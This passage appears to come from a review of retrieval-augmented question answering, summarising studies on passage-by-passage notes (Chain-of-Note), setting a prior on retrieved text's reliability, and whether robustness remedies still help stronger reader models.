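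These results look better than those of Oh and Thorne, whose classifiers failed to recognise harmful passages, but the task is different. Dado and colleagues predict whether five passages together will help, and their best predictors also use the reader's answers or internal state.

### Writing notes on each passage

Having a model explain what each passage contributes may stop it from answering with the first plausible name. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Note*, trained Llama 2 7B to write a short note on every passage before answering. If a passage contains the answer, the note identifies it. If the passage only provides useful background, the model combines it with what it learned in training. If no passage is relevant and the model can't answer from its training either, it outputs "unknown". GPT-4 generated the 10,000 training examples.

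Yu and colleagues varied the share of irrelevant passages among the retrieved ones. The notes raised average EM on three datasets from 39.7% to 47.7% when all the passages were irrelevant, and from 64.9% to 67.7% when none were. Because the notes helped even without irrelevant passages, part of their benefit does not come from resisting irrelevant text.

They also instructed GPT-4 to write notes on the retrieved passages, without training it to do so. The passages alone had lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA from 74.2% to 70.6%, and writing notes brought it back up to 74.6%. On the other two datasets, accuracy with notes was at most 0.4 points higher than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

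The loss of right answers appeared on RealTimeQA, whose questions are about events after Llama 2's training. Exact matches fell from 15.6% to 13.7%, while refusals rose from 6.1% to 15.0%. By subtraction, wrong answers fell by seven points. F1 rose slightly, so some of the lost matches may only be differences in wording.

Writing the notes also slows the model down. Llama 2 took 12 seconds per question with notes and 0.6 seconds without. Yu and colleagues reduced the delay by training the model half the time to write notes and half the time to answer directly. When it answered directly, it was as fast as the ordinary reader model and kept most of the improvement.

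### Setting a prior on the text

When retrieved text and memory disagree, a system needs some basis for choosing between them. Many methods favor one side in advance. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, argue that no fixed rule can suit every collection. They score a system by its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, with refusals counting as zero. If π is the share of answers in the text that are right, a fixed rule scores

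S(π) = π × (score when the text is right) + (1 − π) × (score when it is wrong)

Suppose a reader that relies on its retrieved text scores 70 when the text is right and −60 when it is wrong. It would average 57 with a collection that is right 90% of the time, but −27.5 with one that is right 25% of the time, which is worse than refusing every question.

A large disagreement between a model's memory and the retrieved text shows that one of them is probably wrong, but not which one. AdaCAD gives the text more weight the more it changes the model's predictions. Pham Van and Tran tested it on Llama 3.1 8B with questions that the model could answer from memory but for which the text was wrong. AdaCAD answered 70% of them incorrectly, while an ordinary reader model answered 20% incorrectly and mostly declined the rest.

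Their own system first has the model write down what it knows, six times over, since a model tends to repeat facts it knows and vary its guesses. A small network estimates how likely each statement is to be true. The reader then gives one answer from the text and one from memory, and a second small component, the selector, estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right. The selector was trained on data in which a quarter of the contexts were fully intact, so for a collection with a different π, the system adjusts the odds of every answer that comes from the text:

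new odds = old odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [0.25 / 0.75]

An answer with a probability of 40% has odds of 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.67. If the operator sets π to 0.75, the odds rise ninefold and the probability rises to 86%. If π is 0.10, the odds fall to a third of their original value and the probability falls to 18%. The system returns the most probable answer if its probability exceeds 50%, and otherwise declines to answer.

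Pham Van and Tran tested this on questions for which they supplied facts from a database, after removing or falsifying some of them. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the system scored 45.3 and the best other method scored 29.4. With Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 35.0 and 27.5. The advantage disappeared when nearly all the text was right, because following the text was already close to the best policy.

The system did worse on data from other sources. On ClashEval, where 89% of the documents contained altered facts, the system with Llama scored −29.1. It beat most alternatives, but a method that ignored the documents and declined 62% of the questions scored −9.5. The selector was overconfident, assigning an average probability of 49% to answers that were right 18% of the time. The method also needs a model that can answer reliably from memory. On questions about housing law, which Qwen mostly answered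 wrongly from memory, the system scored 2.0 and an ordinary reader scored 11.4.

It also needs a value for π. Pham Van and Tran used the true share in their main comparison, but an operator would have to estimate it, for example by checking a sample of retrieved passages. This value describes only text that offers an answer, so other parts of the system have to protect against irrelevant text that offers none, such as a passage about Vienna's coffee houses.

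### Whether the gains carry over to stronger readers

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. The newest reader they used was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Dado and colleagues, also writing in 2026, used readers with 8 and 10 billion parameters.

Training a reader to resist distraction may help a stronger reader less. Compared with the best alternative on each dataset, hard training by Amiraz and colleagues improved overall accuracy by an average of 4.9 points for the 3B model and 1.7 for the 8B model. In the ContextFact study, added records corrupted fewer than half as many answers by Opus 5.5 as by a weaker reader, so there was less damage to prevent. The filter in the worked example blocked 73% of corruptions and 21% of corrections. If a stronger reader made the same 14 corrections but only four corruptions, a filter with those rates would prevent 2.9 corruptions and lose 3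 corrections, leaving no net benefit.

Remedies that fall back on closed-book answers could become more useful as those answers improve. When the passage was the top search result, the entailment filter lowered Llama-2-13B's score on Natural Questions by 2.6 points but raised the score of the 70-billion-parameter version, which had better closed-book answers, by 0.4 points. The system with a prior on the text also gained more with the larger Qwen model than with Llama.

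A sensible-looking remedy can fail even with a stronger reader model. Telling GPT-5.1 to check its passages backfired in *FutureBench*, so developers need to retest a remedy on each new reader, with both useful and useless text.
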